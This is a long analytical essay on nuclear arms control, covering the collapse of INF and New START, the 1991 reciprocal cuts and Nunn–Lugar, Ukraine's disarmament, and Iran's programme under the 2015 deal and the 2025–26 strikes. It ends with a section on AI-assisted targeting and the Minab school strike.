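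Russia broke the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia tried to make the programme look legal by testing the missile first at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then at short range from a mobile launcher. The testing began around 2008, seven years after INF inspections ended. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, with NATO's support, and from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020.

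The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute that favours stronger nuclear forces, argues that Washington protects the process of arms control by playing down violations, and "continues to adhere" to agreements that its opponents have already abandoned. It cites the strategist Colin Gray, who thought arms control must fail because the states that need it most are too hostile to accept it. The INF Treaty supports the complaint that Washington is slow to respond, since five years passed between its accusation and its withdrawal. The treaty doesn't support Gray's stronger claim, because two hostile states agreed to it and it permanently eliminated 1,846 Soviet missiles.

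Cheating was also worst under the treaties with the weakest checks. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and inspections for intermediate-range missiles had lapsed. American officials didn't accuse Russia of exceeding New START's warhead limit while inspections continued. In January 2023 they found Russia non-compliant for refusing to let the inspectors back in.

### The end of New START

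In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START but said that Russia would keep to its numerical limits. The next month a senior Russian diplomat announced that Moscow had stopped sending information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). A day later he said Russia would still announce test launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States stopped sharing its own data in response. The limits therefore remained in place for the treaty's last three years, but most of the means of checking compliance were gone.

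The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as the main obstacles to a replacement. Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the offer within hours of the treaty's expiry, and that a State Department official called the treaty's constraints "unacceptable".

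*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast episode from the week the treaty expired, mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, the Russian newspaper Kommersant was writing that the United States and Russia had no treaty, no unwritten understanding and no negotiations on strategic arms, for the first time since the 1970s. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* adds that a few Cold War agreements to prevent accidental war are still in force, but they don't limit any weapons.

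### The problem of three powers

The United States wants China to join the next agreement. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has 620 warheads, compared with military stockpiles of 3,700 in the United States and 4,400 in Russia. The Pentagon forecast in 2022 that China would have about 1,000 by 2030.

A limit on three countries' weapons is harder to design than a limit on two. The United States, Russia and China might each want a force at least as large as those of its two rivals combined, in case they act together. If a, r and c are the sizes of the American, Russian and Chinese forces, the United States wants a ≥ r + c and Russia wants r ≥ a + c. Adding these conditions gives 0 ≥ 2c, so both countries can get what they want only if China has no weapons. The same applies to any other pair and the third country. The problem disappears if each country only wants to be able to retaliate,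 because several submarines at sea can deter two enemies as well as one. Whether a three-way treaty is possible therefore depends a good deal on whether the governments want to match their rivals' numbers or only to be able to retaliate after an attack.

Beijing's reasons for staying out predate its present build-up. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University (2025) argues that American theories of arms control come from two roughly equal superpowers, while China developed a different tradition as the weaker party. It tries to protect its military modernisation, puts building capability ahead of reassuring others, and keeps a great deal secret. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* describes the resulting policy. China won't consider reductions before Russia and the United States make them, and it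 prefers multilateral agreements such as a ban on nuclear tests or a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

China's secrecy is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's argument. If inspectors reveal the location of twenty mobile launchers, a country with several hundred loses little, but a country with fifty may lose its deterrent. China's reluctance should therefore weaken as its force grows and becomes harder to destroy. Wu thinks the old approach faces new challenges for this reason, and another Union of Concerned Scientists article reports his suggestion that China may be near a "new era". But this change is a prediction, and China's November 2025 white paper on arms control repeats that the countries with the largest arsenals must act first.

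Russia has a further condition concerning the British and French arsenals. Its spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in October 2026 that Moscow can't ignore them, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the two countries have 595 warheads between them, nearly as many as China. France has announced that it will stop publishing its warhead count.

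Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated the sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in Geneva. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no timetable and does not mention talks on reductions. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, interviewed in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (2026), thought China came out ahead partly because it avoided committing itself to a three-way negotiation. The Geneva sentence was followed by treaties in 1987 and 1991, but negotiators were already working on the details when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on it.

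### What the two sides have done with their forces

The United States moved first, and by 10 February the Navy had begun to put more missiles on some of its submarines, Semafor reports. The Air Force says it is ready, if ordered, to load more warheads onto its 400 Minuteman III missiles and to make all its B-52 bombers capable of nuclear missions again. According to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, each Minuteman now carries one warhead, 30 of the 76 B-52s carry only conventional weapons, and the Navy could reopen four closed launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. A Minuteman III can carry three warheads, so fully loading all 400 would add 800 warheads, although some missiles would need new parts first.

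The United States could probably expand faster than Russia in the short run. Kristensen and colleagues put its reserve at 1,930 warheads, most of them for long-range weapons, while Russia has about 810 long-range warheads in reserve. This gives supporters of superior force a good reason to welcome the treaty's end. But the advantage may be temporary, because Russia's new missiles can carry more warheads than the ones they replace.

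Il Giornale reports that Moscow has decided to stay within the old limit on deployed warheads. If so, Washington was the side that expanded in the first months without a treaty, largely with China in mind, which doesn't fit the usual complaint that arms control restrains only the side that obeys it. American satellites can count Russian silos and submarines but not the warheads on the missiles inside, and no American inspector has counted those warheads since March 2020.

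## The reciprocal cuts of 1991 and the securing of Soviet weapons

START I took nine years to negotiate, but President Bush planned his next round of nuclear cuts in about three weeks. On 27 September 1991 he said on television that the United States would give up most of its tactical nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement, and he asked Gorbachev to respond with cuts of his own. Gorbachev did so eight days later. Historians call their pledges, which Boris Yeltsin extended in January 1992, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Two months after Bush's speech, Congress voted to help pay for dismantling Soviet weapons, and neither this aid nor the presidential pledges required a new arms control treaty.

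### Osgood's idea

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed something like the 1991 exchange in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a conciliatory step, explains its purpose and invites the rival to respond in any way it likes. It carries out the step on schedule even if the rival says nothing. It keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, and if the rival tries to exploit the step, it responds firmly but without escalating. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger.

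Osgood wanted to avoid a common problem in negotiations, where each side keeps weapons it doesn't need because it might trade them for something. His method also gives each side information about the other. In the assurance game, a state should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose state A thinks there is an even chance that its rival, B, is restrained rather than aggressive. If a restrained rival would match A's step 80 per cent of the time and an aggressive one only 20 per cent, a matching step raises A's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, enough for it to hold back. But A learns little when B scraps weapons it didn't want, because an aggressive rival might do the same. If an aggressive rival would match the step 70 per cent of the time, A's estimate rises only to 53 per cent.

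The method had a mixed record before 1991. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others didn't either. The test ban treaty followed within two months, though negotiators had been working on one for years. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests for about eighteen months, but the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda and went on testing.

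### What the presidents gave up

Even before 1991, some American officials wanted to get rid of part of the tactical arsenal. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes a study by the military's Joint Staff that recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and troublesome, and conventional weapons had become accurate enough to replace most of them. Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's policy chief, opposed the idea.

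Then, in August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within days, but American intelligence had noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces and couldn't tell who controlled the nuclear weapons. Tactical weapons were the biggest worry because they were small, numerous and easier to steal. Bush ordered new proposals in early September. (Corin adds that the fears were partly exaggerated, since the Soviet military had the same concern and had already moved its tactical weapons out of most of the republics.)

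Bush promised to destroy all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including those in Europe and South Korea. He also took tactical weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, ended the bombers' round-the-clock alert, and cancelled a mobile missile. He kept the Air Force's air-dropped bombs and implicitly reserved the right to put the naval weapons back in a crisis.

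Bush telephoned Gorbachev to warn him before the speech, according to a summary of declassified documents on History News Network. Gorbachev replied on 5 October that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of its tactical missiles, and take tactical weapons off its ships. He went further than Bush in some respects, promising to stop nuclear testing for a year and to cut long-range forces to 5,000 warheads instead of the 6,000 that START allowed. Congress halted American tests the following autumn. Yeltsin later promised to also eliminate half of the air force's tactical weapons.

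The National Security Archive (2016) calls the result "real disarmament at lightning speed" and points out that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, note that the presidents could move quickly partly because they did not need legislative approval.

Corin estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, more than under any other nuclear arms control measure. He cites Joshua Handler, a Princeton researcher, who estimated that the American tactical arsenal fell 77 per cent, from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. Handler could only give a range for the Soviet arsenal in 1991, of 15,000 to 21,700 weapons. He put Russia's arsenal ten years later at 3,590, a cut of between 76 and 83 per cent.

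### What nobody checked

The pledges did not provide for inspections or data exchanges, and even the American figures are inconsistent. The United States promised to destroy its entire stock of 850 Lance missile warheads, but official documents show that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* puts the American tactical stockpile below 1,000 by the mid-1990s, while Handler counted 1,670 in 2001.

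Much less is known about Russia's cuts. In November 1991 the CIA judged that Gorbachev's pledges covered almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, which published an excerpt from the assessment, notes that the agency doubted he could carry them out and expected him to ask for American help. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had never reported what happened to several types of weapon it had promised to eliminate. In 2007 a Russian general said that Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 50 per cent in the air force, 60 per cent in the missile defence troops and 30 per cent on the navy's nuclear submarines, but outsiders could not confirm these figures.

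Washington could accept this because it mainly wanted the weapons out of places where Moscow might lose control of them. It worried less about hidden cheating. American missile submarines were secure, so a few thousand undeclared nuclear artillery shells under Moscow's guard would not have changed much. Four days before the Soviet Union dissolved, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to return all their tactical weapons to Russia by July 1992, and they met the deadline.

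Withdrawing warheads before a country breaks up is worth much more than withdrawing them five years later, because even obsolete warheads can explode. The cuts were therefore valuable even if, as sceptics say, both countries were only announcing what they would have done anyway. The United States had already retired several types of tactical weapon, and the Russian legislator Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin gave up were due to become obsolete. If the sceptics are right, the exchange revealed less about Soviet intentions than it seemed to.

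The cuts have only partly lasted. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* estimates that Russia still had about 1,480 non-strategic warheads in mid-2025. Russia has also given its army the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, which is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's promise. In 2023 Putin said he had moved tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus, reversing the withdrawal of 1992.

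The United States is moving the same way. The Navy plans to have a nuclear cruise missile at sea by 2032, Liang reports, and a Senate committee wants new air- and ground-launched tactical weapons too. Donlevy (2026), in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, objects that such weapons make a president more likely to use one, and that nobody knows whether a nuclear exchange would stay limited. That uncertainty also weakens the case against these weapons. Nobody can show how much less dangerous the withdrawals of 1991 made a war in Europe or Asia, although their effect on the risk of theft is much easier to see.

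### American money and Soviet weapons

Returning weapons to Russia did not make them safe. The National Security Archive (2016) counts 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia at the end of 1991, mostly in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The successor states also had poorly guarded uranium and plutonium, and weapons scientists who were barely being paid.

Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend money on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, through a programme that became Cooperative Threat Reduction. The money paid for cranes, cutting tools, armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for warheads. American contractors and engineers worked with local crews to drain missiles of toxic fuel, blow up silos and cut the wings off bombers. In 1994 an American team at the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan packed more than half a tonne of highly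 enriched uranium left over from an abandoned submarine project and flew it to Tennessee.

The work continued for two decades. In 2004 alone, the programme removed 312 warheads from Russian missiles and destroyed 41 SS-18s, each able to carry ten warheads, according to a statement by Lugar (Acronym Institute, 2005). The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the official totals.

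| | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Mobile launchers | 442 | 197 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |

The deactivated warheads in the first row were taken off their missiles or bombers, but Russia kept them. START also required Russia to eliminate many of these missiles and launchers, so the programme deserves only part of the credit. It ensured that a nearly bankrupt government could carry out the treaty.

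A separate deal provides better evidence that warhead material was eliminated. From 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. American monitors visited the plants that diluted it. Russia kept plenty of uranium for new weapons, but the uranium already burned in reactors can no longer be stolen to make a bomb.

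Threat reduction was also cheap. *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (Woolf, 2006) gives the initial budget as $400 million a year, or about 0.14 per cent of a defence budget of roughly $290 billion. At that rate, five years of the programme cost as much as one B-2 bomber, which was about $2 billion including its share of development. For 2013, the Obama administration requested $519.1 million for the Pentagon's part of the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's report of the same title. That was about 0.1 per cent of the Pentagon's base budget request.

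Some of the money achieved nothing. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant in Siberia to dispose of rocket fuel, and learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel to launch satellites. Critics in Congress also complained that American aid freed Russian money for new missiles. They had a point, since Russia was introducing a new long-range missile in the late 1990s. But without the aid, Russia would probably still have paid for that missile first and left the old submarines at the pier with their reactors on board.

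### What force could have done

Military force could have done very little about unguarded Soviet weapons. Air strikes on storage sites would have scattered plutonium, missed any warheads that American intelligence hadn't located, and started a war with whoever controlled the rest. Special forces might have recovered one stolen bomb, but they couldn't have guarded depots across several countries for years. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a thief nobody can identify, or a guard who sells uranium because he hasn't been paid.

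American strength helped indirectly. Bush could give up tactical weapons at little risk because the United States still had missile submarines and the world's best conventional forces. Advocates of military superiority also argue that American military pressure helped bring about the Soviet collapse, and that Moscow would never have let American engineers into its missile bases without that collapse. If they are right, the pressure also helped create the danger that the engineers were there to reduce.

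The objection about Soviet weakness is harder to answer. Moscow cooperated when it was short of money, afraid of losing control of its own weapons and hopeful about the West. The cooperation disappeared as those conditions did. In October 2012 Russia said it would not renew the programme's underlying agreement, which expired the next June. Russian officials said they could now pay for the work themselves, and they disliked the access the programme gave Americans. A narrower arrangement replaced it, but in December 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia ended most of the remaining joint work on securing nuclear material. By then the programme had long been shifting towards work in other countries and towards keeping weapons from terrorists, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes.

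When the joint work ended, Americans lost the ability to see how well Russia guarded its nuclear material. But Russia can't easily replace the submarines and silos it destroyed, so this kind of cooperation can keep some of its value after the political relationship fails.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, which would have been the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal if it had controlled them. Kazakhstan finished sending its warheads to Russia in 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November. NTI (2012), an organisation that Nunn co-founded, points out that the three countries gave up more nuclear weapons than Britain, France and China had combined.

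In return, Ukraine received American money, Russian reactor fuel and the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. None of them promised to defend Ukraine, and American negotiators had insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have sounded like the commitment they gave their NATO allies.

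Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and refused to attend the consultations that Ukraine requested. In 2022 it invaded the rest of the country. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had warned of something like this in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), arguing that Ukraine couldn't hold off Russia with conventional forces and that no Western country would give it a meaningful guarantee. He was right about both the danger and the guarantee. People who distrust arms control see Ukraine as the best example of what happens to a state that gives up its weapons in return for promises.

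The usual reply is that Ukraine never had operational control of the weapons. Moscow held the launch codes, and the long-range missiles, built to reach the United States, were poorly suited to striking nearby Russia. Ukraine also had no factory for making or servicing warheads. To get a working deterrent, it would have had to replace the control systems and maintain the warheads during an economic collapse, while Washington and Moscow tried to stop it. Russia might have attacked before Ukraine finished the work.

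This reply is mostly right, but it can be overstated. Ukraine had physical possession of the weapons, a large missile industry and many capable engineers, so it might have gained control of some of them in time. The cruise missiles on its bombers would have been well suited to a war with Russia. Ukraine therefore gave up a chance of becoming a nuclear power, which had some value even if it was expensive and dangerous to pursue. It is also uncertain how much protection the weapons would have given. Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from occupying part of the Kursk region in 2024, although a full invasion of a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have been much riskier.

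Bush and Gorbachev both kept forces that could survive an attack and retaliate after the cuts of 1991, so each could still have deterred the other if the other had cheated. Ukraine, by contrast, had no such force after 1996 and no ally with a duty to fight for it, so it depended on Russia's continued goodwill. Around 2000, it handed over several hundred of the bombers' cruise missiles to Russia to pay off gas debts. Ukrainian officials say Russia has since fired some of them at Ukraine.

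## Iran's nuclear programme under a deal and under air strikes

Ukraine gave up weapons it had inherited, whereas the United States and its allies have been trying to stop Iran from building its first bomb. Since 2015 they have used an agreement with inspections and, later, air strikes. No other case allows such a direct comparison of the two, but it is a poor experiment because the bombing started after the agreement had broken down and Iran's programme had grown.

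Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons, so it must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspect its nuclear work. It hid some of that work. An opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders revealed another, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on bomb design until 2003 and had continued some of it until 2009. Iran denies that it ever wanted a bomb.

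### The terms of the 2015 deal

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs need about 90 per cent, and centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift sanctions.

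| Subject | Limit or check | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, at Natanz | 10 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Production of centrifuge parts | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium mines and mills | Continuous monitoring | 25 years |

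Before the sanctions ended in January 2016, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, removed some two-thirds of its 19,000 installed centrifuges, and filled the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete. It also let inspectors visit places it hadn't declared. If it refused them access to a suspicious site, resolving the dispute could take up to 24 days. Critics thought this was long enough to hide evidence. That is more plausible for detonator tests than for work with uranium, which leaves traces that are very hard to clean up.

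American officials estimated that Iran would have needed two to three months to make enough material for one bomb before the deal, and at least a year under it. A rough calculation gives similar figures. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. One bomb needs about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and the work required to produce it depends on the starting material.

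| Starting material | Work needed for one bomb (units) |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 |
| 3.67 per cent | 1,460 |
| 20 per cent | 430 |
| 60 per cent | 60 |

These figures assume that the plant reuses its partly enriched waste. Each of Iran's old centrifuges does about 0.9 units of enrichment work a year. Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 of them and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so it could have done the remaining 1,460 units needed for a bomb in about two months. Under the deal, 5,060 centrifuges could do about 4,550 units a year. The permitted stockpile was too small for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, which would have taken about a year.

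The table also shows why the expiry dates mattered. The centrifuge limits were due to loosen around the beginning of 2026, and the limits on enrichment and stockpiles to end in 2031. President Obama admitted in 2015 that by years 13 to 15 the time to a bomb might have shrunk "almost down to zero". Inspections would have continued, but they would have given less warning of a move towards a bomb.

### From compliance to 60 per cent

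The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits on uranium and centrifuges. Iran slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and exported some to get back under it. The Trump administration itself certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017.

On 8 May 2018, Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions. He objected to the deal's expiry dates and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles and support for armed groups. Israel had just published documents that its agents had stolen from a warehouse in Tehran, which described Iran's past weapons work. The documents were good evidence that Iran had lied about that work and kept the knowledge it gained, but not that it was exceeding the deal's limits.

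Iran complied for another year and then broke the limits step by step. In February 2021 it stopped giving inspectors the extra access, including to its centrifuge workshops. That April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The Biden administration tried and failed to restore the deal. By June 2024 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was also worried by public statements in Iran about its ability to make nuclear weapons, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). A year later he complained that Iran still had not credibly answered the agency's questions (UN News, 2025).

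The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, nearly 49 times the limit under the deal. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to 60 per cent. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to that level. The agency uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one bomb. By that measure, the 60 per cent stock, which contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

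American military intelligence thought Iran could produce the material for its first bomb in less than a week. Building the bomb itself would have taken longer, probably months at least. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building one.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, two days before a planned sixth round of talks between America and Iran. It bombed nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists and generals. On 22 June, seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen of the largest conventional bombs in service on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead in the twelve-day war, and Israel counted about 30.

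The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly a new one at Isfahan (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Trump said the programme was "obliterated". An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set it back by months, and the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years.

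Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September, it signed an agreement in Cairo on new inspection procedures and let inspectors into some undamaged sites. But later that month, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 deal to restore United Nations sanctions. In November, the IAEA's board demanded that Iran account for the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

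American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi there to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, repeatedly said that destroying the nuclear programme was a main aim.

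Most of the bombs fell on targets other than nuclear sites. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The damage the IAEA could see at nuclear sites in satellite images was modest by comparison: damaged entrance buildings at Natanz, a badly damaged heavy water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station. The agency's first reports after the campaign differed very little from those it had issued just before.

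The heavy fighting eased in April. On 17 June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement. One option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump soon claimed that Iran had accepted inspections, which Tehran denied, according to CBS News' *Trump says Iran "completely agreed" to nuclear inspections*. The Iranian news site Tabnak reported that Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

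By 1 December, the war was in its tenth month. The American navy was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran refused to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for oil from the Persian Gulf, until the blockade ended. CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* quotes Trump as saying he no longer needed an agreement. Iranian officials threatened to act against American military and civilian interests in the region. A war meant partly to remove a nuclear threat had therefore led to an open-ended naval operation and a threat to the oil trade.

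### What inspectors no longer know

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In the three months before the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, they had access only to the Bushehr power station, where nobody expects Iran to make a bomb. Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Tabnak points out that this isn't evidence that Iran has diverted any of it, but nobody outside Iran can check.

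Inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Without access, the IAEA has been studying commercial satellite images, which in early 2026 showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the material was still near Isfahan. The agency also doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is. Its inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started.

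The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. In November, Iran ruled out sending its uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany then accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

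Iran's refusal would suit a government with something to hide, but it also has an understandable motive. Attacks have twice followed critical findings by the IAEA, and Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. The State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says might tempt inspectors to spy. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem in Iraq.

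Warning time is one way to compare the two policies. It is the time Iran would need to make material for a bomb minus the time others would take to notice. Under the deal this was close to a year. In June 2025, before the strikes, inspectors would probably have noticed quickly, but production might have taken only a week. The strikes probably made production slower, since Iran would have to repair a plant or finish a hidden one, but they also made it much harder to predict when anyone would notice.

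A hidden plant could be small, because enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes 99 per cent of the work of reaching weapons grade. A single cascade of 174 modern centrifuges, each doing about five units of enrichment work a year, could do the last 60 units in less than a month. Whether Iran has such a cascade is unknown. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, well before the bombing.

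### Maven and the school in Minab

The 2026 campaign was also the first major American war in which AI helped select targets on a large scale. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. Officers can ask it for a list of targets, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. It then suggests a unit and weapons for each strike, and updates the list from damage reports after the attack.

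Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Claude as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported more cautiously that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Klare reports that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and brought in OpenAI and others.

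American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said AI let his staff sift huge amounts of data in seconds and decide faster than the enemy could react, but that people still made the final decisions. This speed has military value because a missile launcher that survives the first day may fire the next day. But it also increases the number of mistakes, even if they are rare. If 99.9 per cent of 13,000 target records were correct, 13 would still be wrong.

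One wrong target was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, which American missiles hit on 28 February. The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's compound, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a similar account, based on the Los Angeles Times. The database continued to list the building as a military site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources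 told CNN that officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The platform used to develop targets had displayed those warnings.

AI's role in the Minab school strike is still disputed. Former officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had failed to update the data. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The same article includes Palantir's reply that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended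 the school as a target. No public evidence shows that software decided on the attack by itself.

The two explanations fit together fairly well. Someone failed to correct a record, software passed the record on quickly, and people who were short of time trusted the result. The officials also blamed the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time for checks, and cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians. Those were choices about priorities, and better software would not necessarily have changed them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval alone may not ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). (A false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship, during the same war, raised the different danger of a clash with a nuclear power.)

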